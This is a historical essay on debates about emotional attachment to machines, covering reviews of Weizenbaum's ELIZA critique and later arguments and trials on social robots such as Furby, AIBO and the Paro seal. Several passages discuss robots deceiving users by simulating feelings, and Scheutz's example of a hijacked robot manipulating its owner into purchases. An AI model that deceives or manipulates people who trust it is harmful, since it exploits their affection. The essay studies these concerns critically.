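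McCarthy was right about Weizenbaum's intellectual influences. The book draws on Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, all well-known critics of technological society, and Sarasin finds the new left's talk of alienation throughout it. These influences might make a reader more careful with Weizenbaum's claims about science in general, but they have no bearing on whether people confide in programs that they know to be programs.

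McCarthy and Weizenbaum came closest to the subject of chatbots when they argued about therapy. McCarthy saw only political objections to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and even the surgeon. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. A surgeon needs some of that distance while operating, but Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer "necessarily" led patients to see themselves as objects too. He also believed that it would spread an image of human beings that would do too much harm to human culture. He said people could disagree with this belief, but they would first have to understand it.

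Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy supports his argument less than he seems to have thought. Lobotomy did damage that doctors could observe, so a trial that looked beyond the original symptoms would have counted against it. Researchers could also check whether therapy programs make patients think of themselves as objects, for instance by interviewing them before and after, but Weizenbaum offered no evidence of this kind. Harm to culture is harder to test for, and asking whether patients are cured doesn't settle it, because the harm would fall partly on people who had never used such a program and might take decades to appear.

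McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to show a way to knowledge besides science. That is a fair demand to make of a claim about harm, but it is irrelevant to a claim about deception. Weizenbaum did not separate the two claims. He replied by asking whether any authentic model of man could do without philosophical and moral thinking, and concluded that it was "no wonder we talk past one another."

McCarthy's computer files contain the reply, with a message to the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin below it. Weizenbaum had quoted an internal memo in his book without naming its author. When McCarthy pressed him for the name, Weizenbaum answered that he had promised not to give it. In the message, the writer, evidently McCarthy, asks Fredkin whether he had really agreed to those terms or Weizenbaum had simply announced them. The exchange is minor but typical of the quarrel. Weizenbaum had written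 several paragraphs about what machine therapy might do to patients, but the message is about how he had quoted a colleague.

### Lederberg's second draft

Lederberg sent his review to the *New York Times* and, on 19 March 1976, to McCarthy. This first version, *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976), mentioned ELIZA only in its opening paragraph, where he wrote that people had responded to one of Weizenbaum's programs "as if it were an empathic companion". He then turned to larger matters.

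Lederberg conceded that the AI pioneers of the 1950s had made extravagant predictions that proved wrong. He also accepted that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of being human, "of having shared love", which no machine was likely to have or ought to be given. He therefore expected many realms to remain uniquely human. He even thought that people should distrust any complex program, however clever its designers, until experience had shown how it worked, because each one was in effect a new experiment.

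Lederberg rejected Weizenbaum's suggestion that the human mind might be beyond scientific understanding. He wrote that biologists had once thought chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, and that this belief had done much to delay the discovery of DNA's structure. He also disliked how Weizenbaum attacked colleagues with quotations from twenty years before.

Lederberg rewrote the review after Weizenbaum sent him comments. In a September letter to Buchanan, Weizenbaum (1976) said the changes seemed to be partly a result of his comments. Some of the changes were to the tone. In the first draft, Lederberg wrote that people who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that might follow. He replaced that line with a warning against handing moral decisions to machines out of laziness.

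In the second version of his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg also added a paragraph about therapy. He asked whether the people who typed to ELIZA were really confused, or whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing full well that they were, at best, talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helped people and was worth the money. For the moment, he wrote, the answers were "speculative and anecdotal". He was sceptical about computer therapy himself but did not think his scepticism justified dismissing it. In his view, patients have to do most of the work of understanding themselves, and a machine might help with that much as a book does.

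This was the best answer any of the four gave to what Weizenbaum had seen. Lederberg's first question challenges the weak point, the word "delusional", and his description fits the secretary better than Weizenbaum's does. Both questions also call for research. But he left out the possibility that someone may know a program is only a program, get real comfort from it, and still come to rely on it too much. That possibility has turned out to matter a great deal. Lederberg had mentioned "over-dependence" on computers in his opening paragraph as one of Weizenbaum's worries, but neither of his questions was about dependence.

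Few people can have read the paragraph at the time. The *New York Times Book Review* had requested and accepted the review but, as far as Lederberg knew, never published it. Stanford's computer science department planned to issue it in a memo with the reviews by McCarthy and Buchanan.

### Buchanan's argument without the users

Buchanan wrote the most careful of the reviews, for the medical journal *Pharos*. Since Weizenbaum had spread his case over 280 pages, Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, tried, with some misgivings, to reduce it to a short argument. It runs roughly as follows:

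1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe everything in human experience.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

He found the first premise hard to apply because people sometimes want to be anonymous, for example when they vote. He also argued that even if the second premise is true, computers might sometimes replace people without wronging anyone, depending on what "dehumanised" means. He's right about this, because to reach the conclusion Weizenbaum would also have to show that a machine with only partial understanding treats the person it deals with as less than whole. Few patients feel dehumanised by a blood test, even though it involves no understanding of them.

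The reconstruction is fair to much of the book but leaves out DOCTOR's users. Buchanan gave them one sentence, explaining that Weizenbaum took several examples from psychiatry partly because he was profoundly disturbed that "others read too much into a simple program." A critic could refute the whole three-step argument without addressing the claim that people bond with programs, and could also accept that claim but see nothing wrong with the bonds.

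Like Lederberg, Buchanan admitted that AI researchers had overstated their case, and he thought they should have said that computers would complement human problem-solvers, not replace them. He agreed that managers and doctors sometimes hid behind programs that nobody understood. He proposed building programs that could show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and leaving their use to competent people who were ready to overrule them. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it does little for someone who already knows what a program is and grows fond of it anyway.

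Buchanan also quoted the book's rule that Weizenbaum's colleagues should avoid any project that would substitute a computer for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". This is the closest the book comes to a rule against companion apps. Buchanan then moved directly to a letter Weizenbaum had published in *Science* that July, which attacked research on recombinant DNA. He went on to criticise a different rule, against projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, because it would forbid almost any research worth doing. This is a good objection to that rule, but it does not address the one about respect and love.

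Weizenbaum thought well of the review. In the September letter he told Buchanan that he did not find it offensive and so did not feel "compelled by anger" to respond. He added that it was deep enough to deserve a carefully written answer, which he did not expect to have time to write. The memo was therefore to include his reply to McCarthy, whose review had angered him, but no reply to the other two reviews.

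### Fair complaints

All the reviewers had reason to complain about the book's tone. Kuipers thought it raised important concerns, but that its shrill accusations and personal attacks on AI researchers would distract readers from them. Buchanan complained of "backbiting" and digressions. These complaints don't show that Weizenbaum was wrong, but he should have expected researchers to respond to his insults when he was also asking them to change their work.

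Some of his claims about science were careless too. In *Partisan Review*, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that science "deliberately and consciously plans to distort reality" and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. His example was Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, who had observed that an ant is quite simple and that its path looks complicated mainly because the ground is. But Simon said openly that this simplification left out the ant's cells and molecules. In the same article, Weizenbaum described the compulsive programmer's fantasies of omnipotence and, within a few sentences, traced the same passion for certainty in science, philosophy and religion. A scientist could easily read this as a diagnosis of himself.

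Buchanan's most serious charge was "anti-rationalism". Weizenbaum had asked why a scientist should need to explain a reason such as the duty to protect life. Buchanan replied that scientists who stop a line of research owe the public their reasons just as much as those who continue, because voters and legislators cannot decide sensibly without them. Buchanan was surely right, and the point applies to any warning about technology, including the one about emotional bonds.

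Lederberg made a related complaint, that it was difficult to discuss particular policies with Weizenbaum because he rejected instrumental reason in human affairs altogether. Weizenbaum used the term for reasoning about the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. A University of St Andrews lecture slide gives one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. The example explains his fear very well, but if someone offers to compare the good that a therapy program does with the harm, he can reply that making the comparison is already a mistake.

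Weizenbaum's position was not irrational, since most people accept that some things are wrong whatever the benefits, and he gave reasons for objecting to machine therapy. But his position made the warning awkward to act on. A researcher who agreed with him completely could refuse to build such programs, while one who half agreed and wanted to build a less harmful one would have learned little from his book.

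The critics could also have said more about the lack of data. Weizenbaum had not followed a single user of DOCTOR over time, and he seems never to have run the experiments he proposed in 1966, though he had the program, willing users and a university post. Even a small published study would have made it harder for reviewers to treat the subject as a matter of opinion.

### Whose question was it?

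Sociologists of science use the term "boundary work" for how members of a field decide what belongs to it and who may speak for it. The reviews contain some of this. When McCarthy connected the book with the new left and the encounter-group movement, he moved it out of computer science and into politics. By remarking that others had read too much into ELIZA, Buchanan treated the response to the program as a fact about the public rather than something programmers had to study. Lederberg said that Weizenbaum's prophecy about the limits of machines was beyond the range of scientific criticism. He was right about the prophecy, but the book also contained other material.

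Few of these responses look like attempts to silence anyone. Buchanan ended by saying that the book "deserves discussion and contemplation" and that it raised questions all scientists had to answer for themselves. Stanford was ready to print Weizenbaum's angry reply next to the reviews. Weizenbaum also drew boundaries himself, since a large part of his message was that computer science should stay out of certain human tasks. And in 1976 it was not obvious which field should study how people feel about a program. Robert Abelson of Yale, whose review Sarasin quotes, found Weizenbaum's criticism of technology private and idiosyncratic, although as a psychologist he might have seemed a natural person to take up the question.

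Lederberg warned that Weizenbaum's technical reputation would make the book's "lyrical anti-technology slogans" more persuasive to the public. Mumford had counted on that effect. The historian Zachary Loeb reports that Weizenbaum's acknowledgements credit Mumford with convincing him that it sometimes matters when a scientist repeats what humanists "have been shouting for ages".

### A critic with allies

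Popular accounts usually portray Weizenbaum as a man who broke with his own field. The Guardian's *'A certain danger lurks there'* (2023) describes in its headline how the inventor of the first chatbot "turned against AI". The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* presents him as a social critic who was a computer scientist only in name. Both accounts contain some truth, but they make it easy to assume that nobody in the field shared his concerns.

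Loeb disputes the picture of Weizenbaum as a "lone Jeremiah". He uses Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford to show that Mumford read the whole manuscript and encouraged Weizenbaum for years, and that Weizenbaum saw himself as one of a group of critics that included Arendt, Ellul and Roszak. Weizenbaum had also voiced his worries before he published ELIZA. At a 1965 RAND Corporation symposium, he called computers potentially dangerous instruments and said that computer professionals must learn to say "I will not do this".

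Weizenbaum had sympathisers inside computing too. In November 1974 he told Mumford that graduate students in AI had read the manuscript and agreed that its subjects should at least be on the agenda. In March 1976 he reported that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and shared his concerns, though they had not said so publicly. Weizenbaum is the only source for these conversations, and people tend to be polite to an author. Still, if even some of them meant it, the published reviews make his colleagues look more united against him than they were. The March 1976 letter also describes a friendlier exchange with McCarthy, who told Weizenbaum that he wrote in a style learned from Mumford and was puzzled to see him pleased.

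Reviewers outside AI were divided, and Sarasin thinks favourable reviews slightly outnumbered hostile ones in the English-language journals. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt sided entirely with what he called Weizenbaum's rational humanism. In the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, the computer scientist Hermann Flessner summarised the book at length and praised it. Another sociologist, John Crowther, thought it might comfort humanists but had little to offer anyone who wanted to use computers to study society. The novelist Stanisław Lem, the harshest reviewer, said the discussion of AI was about where the Soviet debate had been twenty years earlier. He also argued that the dangers came from global structures of power, and that moral appeals to scientists drew attention away from these. Lem had a point, because Weizenbaum wanted individual researchers to find the courage to refuse, and an institution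 can carry on by hiring somebody else.

The book had many readers. The Book-of-the-Month Club offered it as an alternate selection, and the German edition reached its fifteenth printing in 2020. Sarasin adds that criticism of machine civilisation was close to common sense in the 1970s, when Charles Reich's *The Greening of America* was a bestseller.

But most of these supporters were backing Weizenbaum's general critique. Mumford feared a society that turned people into parts of a vast machine, and had been writing about technology long before chatbots existed. He and the others Weizenbaum named had little reason to care whether a secretary at MIT wanted privacy while typing to a chatbot. Weizenbaum's own focus also shifted toward the general critique. In a 1977 newspaper article that Loeb quotes, he wrote that we may have even more to fear from people who act like computers than from computers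 "programmed to pretend to be human". His supporters could agree with nearly everything he wrote without ever discussing emotional attachment to a program.

The book came out in Britain in 1984. According to the magazine reviewer Theo Wood in *Idle Worship*, it received a fair amount of press attention, mainly because of a new preface in which Weizenbaum attacked the craze for computer games.

### The geriatric robot

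In 1983 *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plans for intelligent computers, gave Weizenbaum another chance to warn specifically about emotional attachment to machines, and he used it well. Pamela McCorduck wrote the book with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL with Lederberg and Buchanan. One of the future machines they described was a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people. Best of all, they wrote, it would listen. It would ask to hear the same stories again without tiring of them, and it would mean it. They dismissed the objection that human caretakers ought to do all this, because humans "grow bored, get greedy, want variety".

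Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that October. He objected that such a robot would systematically lie to old people by telling them that it understood their stories and enjoyed listening. Sparrow would make a very similar claim of deception against robot pets nineteen years later. Weizenbaum also had a good reply to the argument that many patients prefer a computer to a doctor. He wrote that nobody seemed to ask what it was about doctors, or their working conditions, that made patients prefer the computer. He suggested that it might be better to find that out and fix it.

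But he had opened the review with a quiz. He quoted a passage from the book about intellectuals who ignore the computer, left out the name of the machine, and asked readers to imagine Josef Goebbels saying the same thing about Nazism. He then mentioned Stalin and General Pinochet. Much of the rest of the review is about military funding, missing references and the authors' habit of praising each other in the third person.

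In December the magazine printed an exchange of letters between Weizenbaum and the two authors, Feigenbaum and McCorduck. They called him "the Torquemada of computing" and made fun of the comparison with Goebbels. They wrote that his friends in computer science were "really getting bored" with hearing the same thing for a decade. They said the geriatric robot was "an obvious sendup" and offered to build him a program that could recognise a joke. They did not discuss whether it would be wrong for a machine to tell a lonely person that it enjoyed the conversation.

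The passage may have been a joke, though it is hard to tell apart from the serious predictions around it. Weizenbaum answered that this made no difference. He thought even a machine invented as a parody "can (and will) be created", and that this one fitted the world described in the rest of the book.

The argument over automated therapy lasted for several decades, according to Meier, a philosopher who has recently returned to it. By the 2010s, however, it seemed dated to some readers. In *What I'm Reading This Week*, the American scholar Christian Sandvig (2015) described Weizenbaum's book as a lively contribution to a debate that "has now passed by". As an example, he cited Weizenbaum's serious discussion of whether computers would one day serve as psychotherapists.

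## Social robots: fieldwork and ethical argument against measured benefits

By the time Sandvig wrote that, people had been arguing for more than a decade about a newer kind of machine, the social robot, which is a physical machine built to draw social responses from people. From the late 1990s companies sold social robots as toys and pets, and researchers tried them out on old people in nursing homes. Sherry Turkle and several philosophers warned that people would grow attached to these machines and lose something by it. Their warnings were widely read, but they rested on interviews and arguments, while the people who wanted to use the robots could run trials. A trial could give a nursing-home manager a measure of whether a robot seal calmed the residents, but not of whether their families would slowly come to think a seal was company enough.

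### Turkle's change of mind

Turkle was teaching courses on computers and society with Weizenbaum at MIT when his book came out in 1976, but she did not share his alarm. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she recalls that ELIZA seemed no more threatening than "an interactive diary". The program was so simple that its users could see how far it was from a person, and she assumed, much as Lederberg had, that they were knowingly pretending.

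Sherry Turkle's first book on computers, *The Second Self* (1984), was about how computers changed the way people thought about their own minds. She has since described herself in those years as "full of hope and optimism", according to Peter Lopatin's 2012 review in The New Atlantis, *Friendship Does Not Compute*. The children she met in the early 1980s thought computers were "sort of alive" because they could think, but saw people as different because people had feelings.

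Toy companies began to sell machines that seemed to have feelings. The Tamagotchi, the craze of 1997, was a plastic egg with a tiny screen showing a creature that grew up if its owner fed, cleaned and amused it, and died otherwise. Parents looked after the creatures during school hours, and the toys' beeping became a familiar noise in business meetings. Turkle concluded that people become attached to a machine most reliably when they have to take care of it. She calls machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs of their own "relational artifacts".

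She also reconsidered ELIZA, writing in 2007 that perhaps the students had simply been happy to talk to a machine, and had not been pretending to talk to a person. She had worked beside Weizenbaum and knew his warning at first hand, but she took decades to accept it, and did so more because of new machines than because of his argument.

### Furbies, Cog and a robot doll

In one of Turkle's studies, 30 primary-school children took home a Furby, a furry robot that starts by speaking its own language and gradually switches to English. Most of the children grew fond of theirs and were convinced they had taught it to speak. When the Furbies began to break, most refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". The children told Turkle there was an animal kind of alive and "a Furby kind of alive".

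In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Its main developer, Brian Scassellati, then showed each child how Cog tracked movement and imitated people, and displayed its program as a long list of instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining a program would end people's fascination with it, and this was a better test of that hope than one secretary's reaction. The explanation again failed to have that effect, although some of the children may have understood it and gone on playing anyway.

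Experts also became attached to robots. Cynthia Breazeal led the design of Kismet, a robot head that responds to faces and tones of voice. When she finished her doctorate and had to leave Kismet in the laboratory, she felt a sharp sense of loss and said that building another would not be the same.

Turkle's team also took robots into nursing homes in Massachusetts. Andy, 74, had a My Real Baby, a robot doll made for little girls. He thought it looked like his ex-wife, and said that seeing its face when he woke up made him feel that somebody was watching over him. Ruth, 72, was depressed because her son had broken off contact. She decided that Paro, a robot seal, was sad too, and she stroked it and told it that life was hard. The staff and families liked having the seal there, and many of the families found it easier to leave a parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall.

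It is hard to begrudge Ruth her comfort. Turkle objected, in a 2013 talk reported by Live Science, that when old people talk, "younger people are supposed to be listening". She also records the best case for the other side, made by Richard, a former colleague severely disabled in a car accident. One carer had pulled him by the hair and another had dragged him by his tubes, which he said a robot would never do. But he still preferred the person, because that person "had a story" he could find out about.

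*Alone Together* (2011) describes Edna, a woman in her eighties. Turkle's team brought her a My Real Baby, a robotic doll, while her two-year-old great-granddaughter, Amy, was visiting. According to the New Atlantis review, Edna looked after the doll for most of an hour. When Amy offered her a biscuit, Edna told her to hush because the baby was sleeping. Edna had no dementia, knew the doll was mechanical, and was soon embarrassed.

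Turkle concluded from cases like these that people had reached a "robotic moment", when they were ready for the company of robots although no robot was yet worth having as company. She feared that people who got used to robots, which require so little of them, would find each other too much trouble. *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (Turkle, 2018), a newspaper essay, describes how the old argument from scarcity shifts from robots being "better than nothing" to their being better than people, because they don't fall ill, leave or break anyone's heart. Turkle wrote that her technologist colleagues seemed to accuse her of "species chauvinism".

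Sherry Turkle's new book applies the same ideas to chatbots. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on the book, reports that she calls it a deception whenever a program says "I". She also predicts that generations who grow up with chatbots "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". Her warnings are among the most widely noticed in this history. The *Reviews* page of her website lists an Editor's Choice in the *New York Times* and several starred reviews, though authors' websites seldom quote unfavorable reviews.

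### What two boys can show

Turkle's evidence that people have changed is much weaker than her evidence that they bond with machines. In 1983 she asked a teenage boy whom he would talk to about dating problems. He said his father, because a machine could never understand relationships. In 2008 she asked a boy of the same age from the same neighbourhood, and he preferred a robot with a large database of relationships to a father who might give bad advice. She told her audience that in 25 years human fallibility had gone from an endearment to "an unnecessary liability".

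Two boys are too few to show that attitudes changed. The second may have been unusual, or on worse terms with his father. The meaning of "robot" had also changed, because by 2008 teenagers had used search engines and knew what a large database could do. To establish a change in attitudes, researchers would have to put the same questions to large, comparable groups of teenagers every few years. They would still need interviews to find out that an attitude exists and what it is like to hold it, so that they know what to ask in the survey. Lopatin raised a related doubt when he asked whether the world had lost its innocence since 1984 or only Turkle had.

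Her studies also lacked a comparison. She argues that a Furby differs from a teddy bear because a child has to imagine what the bear wants, while the Furby makes demands of its own. *The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) describes a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues that tested a similar distinction. Preschool children played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. Around two-thirds of them credited AIBO with mental states, but the children said very similar things about the stuffed dog. They behaved differently towards the two, however, mistreating the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They were also warier of AIBO and more often acted as if it would respond.

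This supports Turkle's distinction but also shows a weakness in her method. She relied largely on what children said, and the children in Kahn's study did not distinguish the robot from the toy when they talked about them. Novelty is also a problem, since Edna had the doll for an hour and Turkle describes another study, in which 60 children met Cog and Kismet, as one of "first encounters".

### Sparrow on robot dogs

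Philosophers did not need to wait for data of this kind. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, took up the suggestion that robot pets could comfort lonely old people. He was writing mainly about AIBO, of which Sony had sold some 90,000. The company's publicity insisted that AIBO was no toy but "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pet improves a lonely person's life mainly through a relationship, and the relationship depends on the animal having experiences and needs of its own.
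2. A robot has no experiences, so it can only imitate its side of the relationship.
3. Anyone who gets the same comfort from a robot must therefore believe, consciously or not, that it cares about them.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world as it is.
5. A company that makes robots in the hope or expectation that people will fall into this mistake does them a wrong.

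To support the last two steps, Sparrow imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are going to balls and on skiing trips. They might be overjoyed and even choose to stay connected after learning the truth, but few of us would think we had treated them rightly. He adds in a footnote that if happiness were all that mattered, it would be simpler to hand out opiates.

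The third step is the weak one because Sparrow accepts that most owners know very well that their pet is a robot, so he has to place the mistaken belief in the subconscious, where it is difficult to check. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, explains the same feelings differently. People are moved by characters in novels and films without thinking that the characters exist, and nobody accuses them of deluding themselves. An AIBO owner may be doing something similar. This explanation seems right for a healthy adult who enjoys an hour with a robot dog, but it is less convincing for someone with dementia who may not know what the robot is, or for someone who lives with a fiction all day without a break.

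Sparrow's second argument doesn't depend on delusion. He thought it perverse to use robots to relieve old people's isolation when society's treatment of old people largely caused it. A robot pet also leaves each family to buy its own answer to a shared problem. *In the Hands of Machines* (2006), a later paper on robots in the care of the old, criticized "grandiose claims" and headlines such as "Robot to keep elderly from going senile". It also warned that residents of care homes with robots might get less human contact. Researchers could measure a loss of contact, which they couldn't do with the duty to see the world accurately.

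Sparrow's argument implied little for manufacturers, however. He allowed that companies could keep selling robot pets as entertainment, and that his objection would lapse if a robot acquired a real personality. He also said twice that robot pets were far from the most urgent issue facing society. That was honest, but it gave busy officials little reason to act.

### Robot nannies

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, made a larger claim about harm. Companies in Japan and South Korea were developing robots that could watch over small children, play games with them and recognise their faces. In online reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot, one parent wrote that her son now called it "Kitty Mommy" and had stopped asking to go to the park. The Sharkeys said they could not confirm that these reviews were genuine.

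The Sharkeys begin with evidence that children bond with robots. In one study, a humanoid robot called QRIO spent five months in a day-care centre, where toddlers aged 10 to 24 months hugged it, looked after it and came to treat it more as a peer than as a toy. The Sharkeys then turn to research on attachment in psychologists' strict sense, the tie between an infant and its carer. A secure tie depends on the carer working out why a child is upset, because a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one whose parents were shouting the night before. A robot may recognise a sad face and respond promptly, but it cannot work out the cause. A child left mostly or wholly to a robot would therefore probably form an insecure attachment or develop an attachment disorder.

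The Sharkeys were less strict than Sparrow about deception. A puppet show also gives small children the illusion of minds that aren't there, and does no harm. They thought the illusion becomes wrong when someone uses it to draw a child into a false relationship, or when it leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

No experiment could test the Sharkeys' main prediction, because it would be unethical to give children to robots to raise. The existing studies were short, exposed children to robots for limited periods each day, and mostly had adults supervising. The Sharkeys relied instead on studies of depressed or neglectful human mothers, in what they called a "smash and grab raid" on developmental psychology. Those studies are a reasonable basis for guessing at the effects of near-total robot care, but a much weaker one for a child who spends an hour a day with a robot and the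 rest with people.

In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) observed that many more companies were by then producing robots for the care or companionship of children and the elderly. They worried about isolation, deception and loss of dignity among old people, but also cited some evidence that robot pets did them good.

### The roboticists reply

Interaction Studies printed the robot nannies paper with more than a dozen commentaries in *Volume 11, Issue 2* (2010), so this warning got a fuller answer than Weizenbaum's did. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse, in "Time will tell – why it is too early to worry", expected robots to become good enough at social interaction to engage children over long periods. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, replied that this was "part of the problem and not the solution".

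Two other commentaries argued that children are not so easily fooled. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who design robots to assist in therapy and education, reported that the children in their studies, aged 5 to 15, quickly saw that a robot was less socially intelligent than a person. Javier Movellan thought that any child over nine months could judge a robot's limits within minutes. The Sharkeys pointed out that Movellan had worked on the QRIO study, which reported that children bonded with the robot. These views need not conflict, since children may grasp a robot's limits and still grow fond of it.

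Feil-Seifer, Matarić and others also defended carefully designed robots that add to human care. The Sharkeys wrote that they valued such research but worried about what companies would do with it. The two sides hardly disagreed on this point, since the researchers were defending supervised robots with a limited purpose and the Sharkeys were attacking products that busy parents might leave switched on.

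Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, replied to the Sharkeys in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*. She predicted that companies, afraid of being sued, would undersell their robots by labeling them toys or monitors, and that parents would treat the robots much as they treat television. She also warned that the Sharkeys' story of damage was so extreme that people might ignore the important parts of their warning.

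Her prediction about marketing looks too hopeful. Sony had already told customers that AIBO had real emotions. Liability law works best for physical injuries, such as those from a child's fall down the stairs. The Sharkeys noted that psychological harm is hard to attribute to a product, because a parent or the child's temperament may be to blame. But she was right about the extreme story. The Sharkeys admitted that they had deliberately chosen the worst case, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards. They reported that nearly every commentator agreed that leaving children entirely to robots would be a bad idea. But nobody was openly selling robots for that purpose, and the agreement did not settle any questions about the part-time use that parents were likely to make of them.

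Bryson had a worry similar to Turkle's. She thought that because machines are more predictable than people, some children might acquire "a life-long preference for machines to humans". She suggested studying people who choose computer opponents over human ones in online games. She also thought that AI companions might steady some children, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out.

Blay Whitby imagined parents who at first limit a child's hours with a robot, then give way under pressure of work. He hoped that professional codes would slow manufacturers down. Movellan considered even the suggestion of guidelines offensive to parents and teachers. Zoll and Spielhagen went further than the Sharkeys, arguing that makers should have to show that a robot benefits children, not merely that it does no harm. If anyone had adopted that rule, companies would have had to pay for the missing research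 before selling their robots.

### Scheutz and the one-sided bond

Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist, worried less about how an emotional bond with a robot affects a person than about how someone else could exploit it. An early abstract of his paper *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* gives the example of a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it persuade its owner to buy things. Between people, empathy and guilt usually limit this sort of manipulation, but a robot has neither to restrain it.

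Scheutz's argument is stronger than his example. It requires only that the owner be fond enough of the robot to take its advice, even if the owner isn't deluded, unhappy or dependent. It doesn't require a hacker either, because the company that sells the robot has the same access to the owner and a better reason to use it. Scheutz also weakened his case by suggesting that social robots might "possibly completely destroy human societies", which invites the objection that Bryson made to the Sharkeys.

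As a remedy, he proposed giving complex robots mechanisms for processing emotion that could become the basis of real feelings about themselves and others. If that worked, it would also answer Sparrow's objection. But nobody knew how to build such a robot, and a company that profits from its customers' affection has no obvious reason to give its product feelings of its own.

### Ten weeks with a robot seal

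Meanwhile, other researchers were measuring how robots affected patients. Most of them used Paro, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and responds to touch and sound. Small trials had reported less loneliness, agitation and depression among people who spent time with it. In one trial (Robinson et al., 2013), nursing-home residents also talked more to one another when Paro was in the room, which is some evidence against the fear that robots isolate people.

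*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these trials, which enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers assigned whole homes at random, because residents of the same home might have got hold of each other's seals. In nine homes, 138 people had sessions with Paro. In ten homes, 140 people had the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, as a plush toy. The other 137 people, in nine homes, had their usual care.

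Each session lasted 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. An assistant handed over the seal, read out a short script and left the person to use it as they liked. Earlier studies had used a human helper to encourage people, which made it impossible to tell whether the robot or the helper had caused any benefits. Observers coded video recordings for how long each person looked at the seal, talked, or seemed pleased or agitated. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about agitation.

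The table shows the main results after ten weeks as effect sizes, which compare the gap between two groups with the ordinary variation among people. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | Paro against the plush toy | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with Paro (0.61) | Not compared |
| Talking | More with Paro (0.29) | Not compared |
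| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (0.20) |
| Agitation, from video | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.12) |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Part of the benefit was novelty. In a separate week-by-week analysis, Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, the advantage had disappeared. People with Paro also showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in the first and fifth weeks. In the recordings, this anger came from a small group of residents, who were upset when, for example, other people handled the seal or an assistant took it away.

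Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, and that Paro may help while staff are busy but should never replace staff time. Their assessment was much more modest than earlier press coverage.

The plush toy is also relevant to Sparrow's argument, although the trial was not about ethics. Disabling the robotics removed the simulated feelings, and the trial found no clear loss of pleasure or calm. If that is generally true, a care home can get most of the benefit without a machine that simulates feelings. Some people with dementia may also mistake a plush seal for a live one, but no company has programmed the toy to encourage that mistake.

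The trial barely tests Turkle's worries. Thirty 15-minute sessions come to seven and a half hours, far too little to change anyone's idea of companionship. The participants had dementia and were about 85 on average, whereas Turkle worried most about children and about the relatives who stop visiting. A randomised trial could not easily test those fears anyway. If a whole society comes to expect less of people because it has robots, the change affects the usual-care group as much as the group given a robot seal, so comparing the two will not reveal it.

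Some of the slower effects could have been measured, though. Researchers could have tested the claim that robots displace human contact by counting family visits and the minutes staff spent with each resident, in homes with and without robots, for a few years. Instead, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (2018), an economic study within the same trial, examined the cost of reducing agitation and medication. Care homes reasonably want to know this. But a manager can weigh a small reduction in agitation against the price of a robotic seal, and has no way to include Turkle's worry in that calculation.

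### Who paid, and what nobody studied

The acknowledgements don't show industry backing favourable research over criticism. The National Science Foundation, the Mitchell Kapor Foundation and the chip maker Intel helped fund Turkle's research. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a public body, paid for the Paro trial and had no part in its design or reporting. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, lent five of the seals, but the results were not especially favourable to them.

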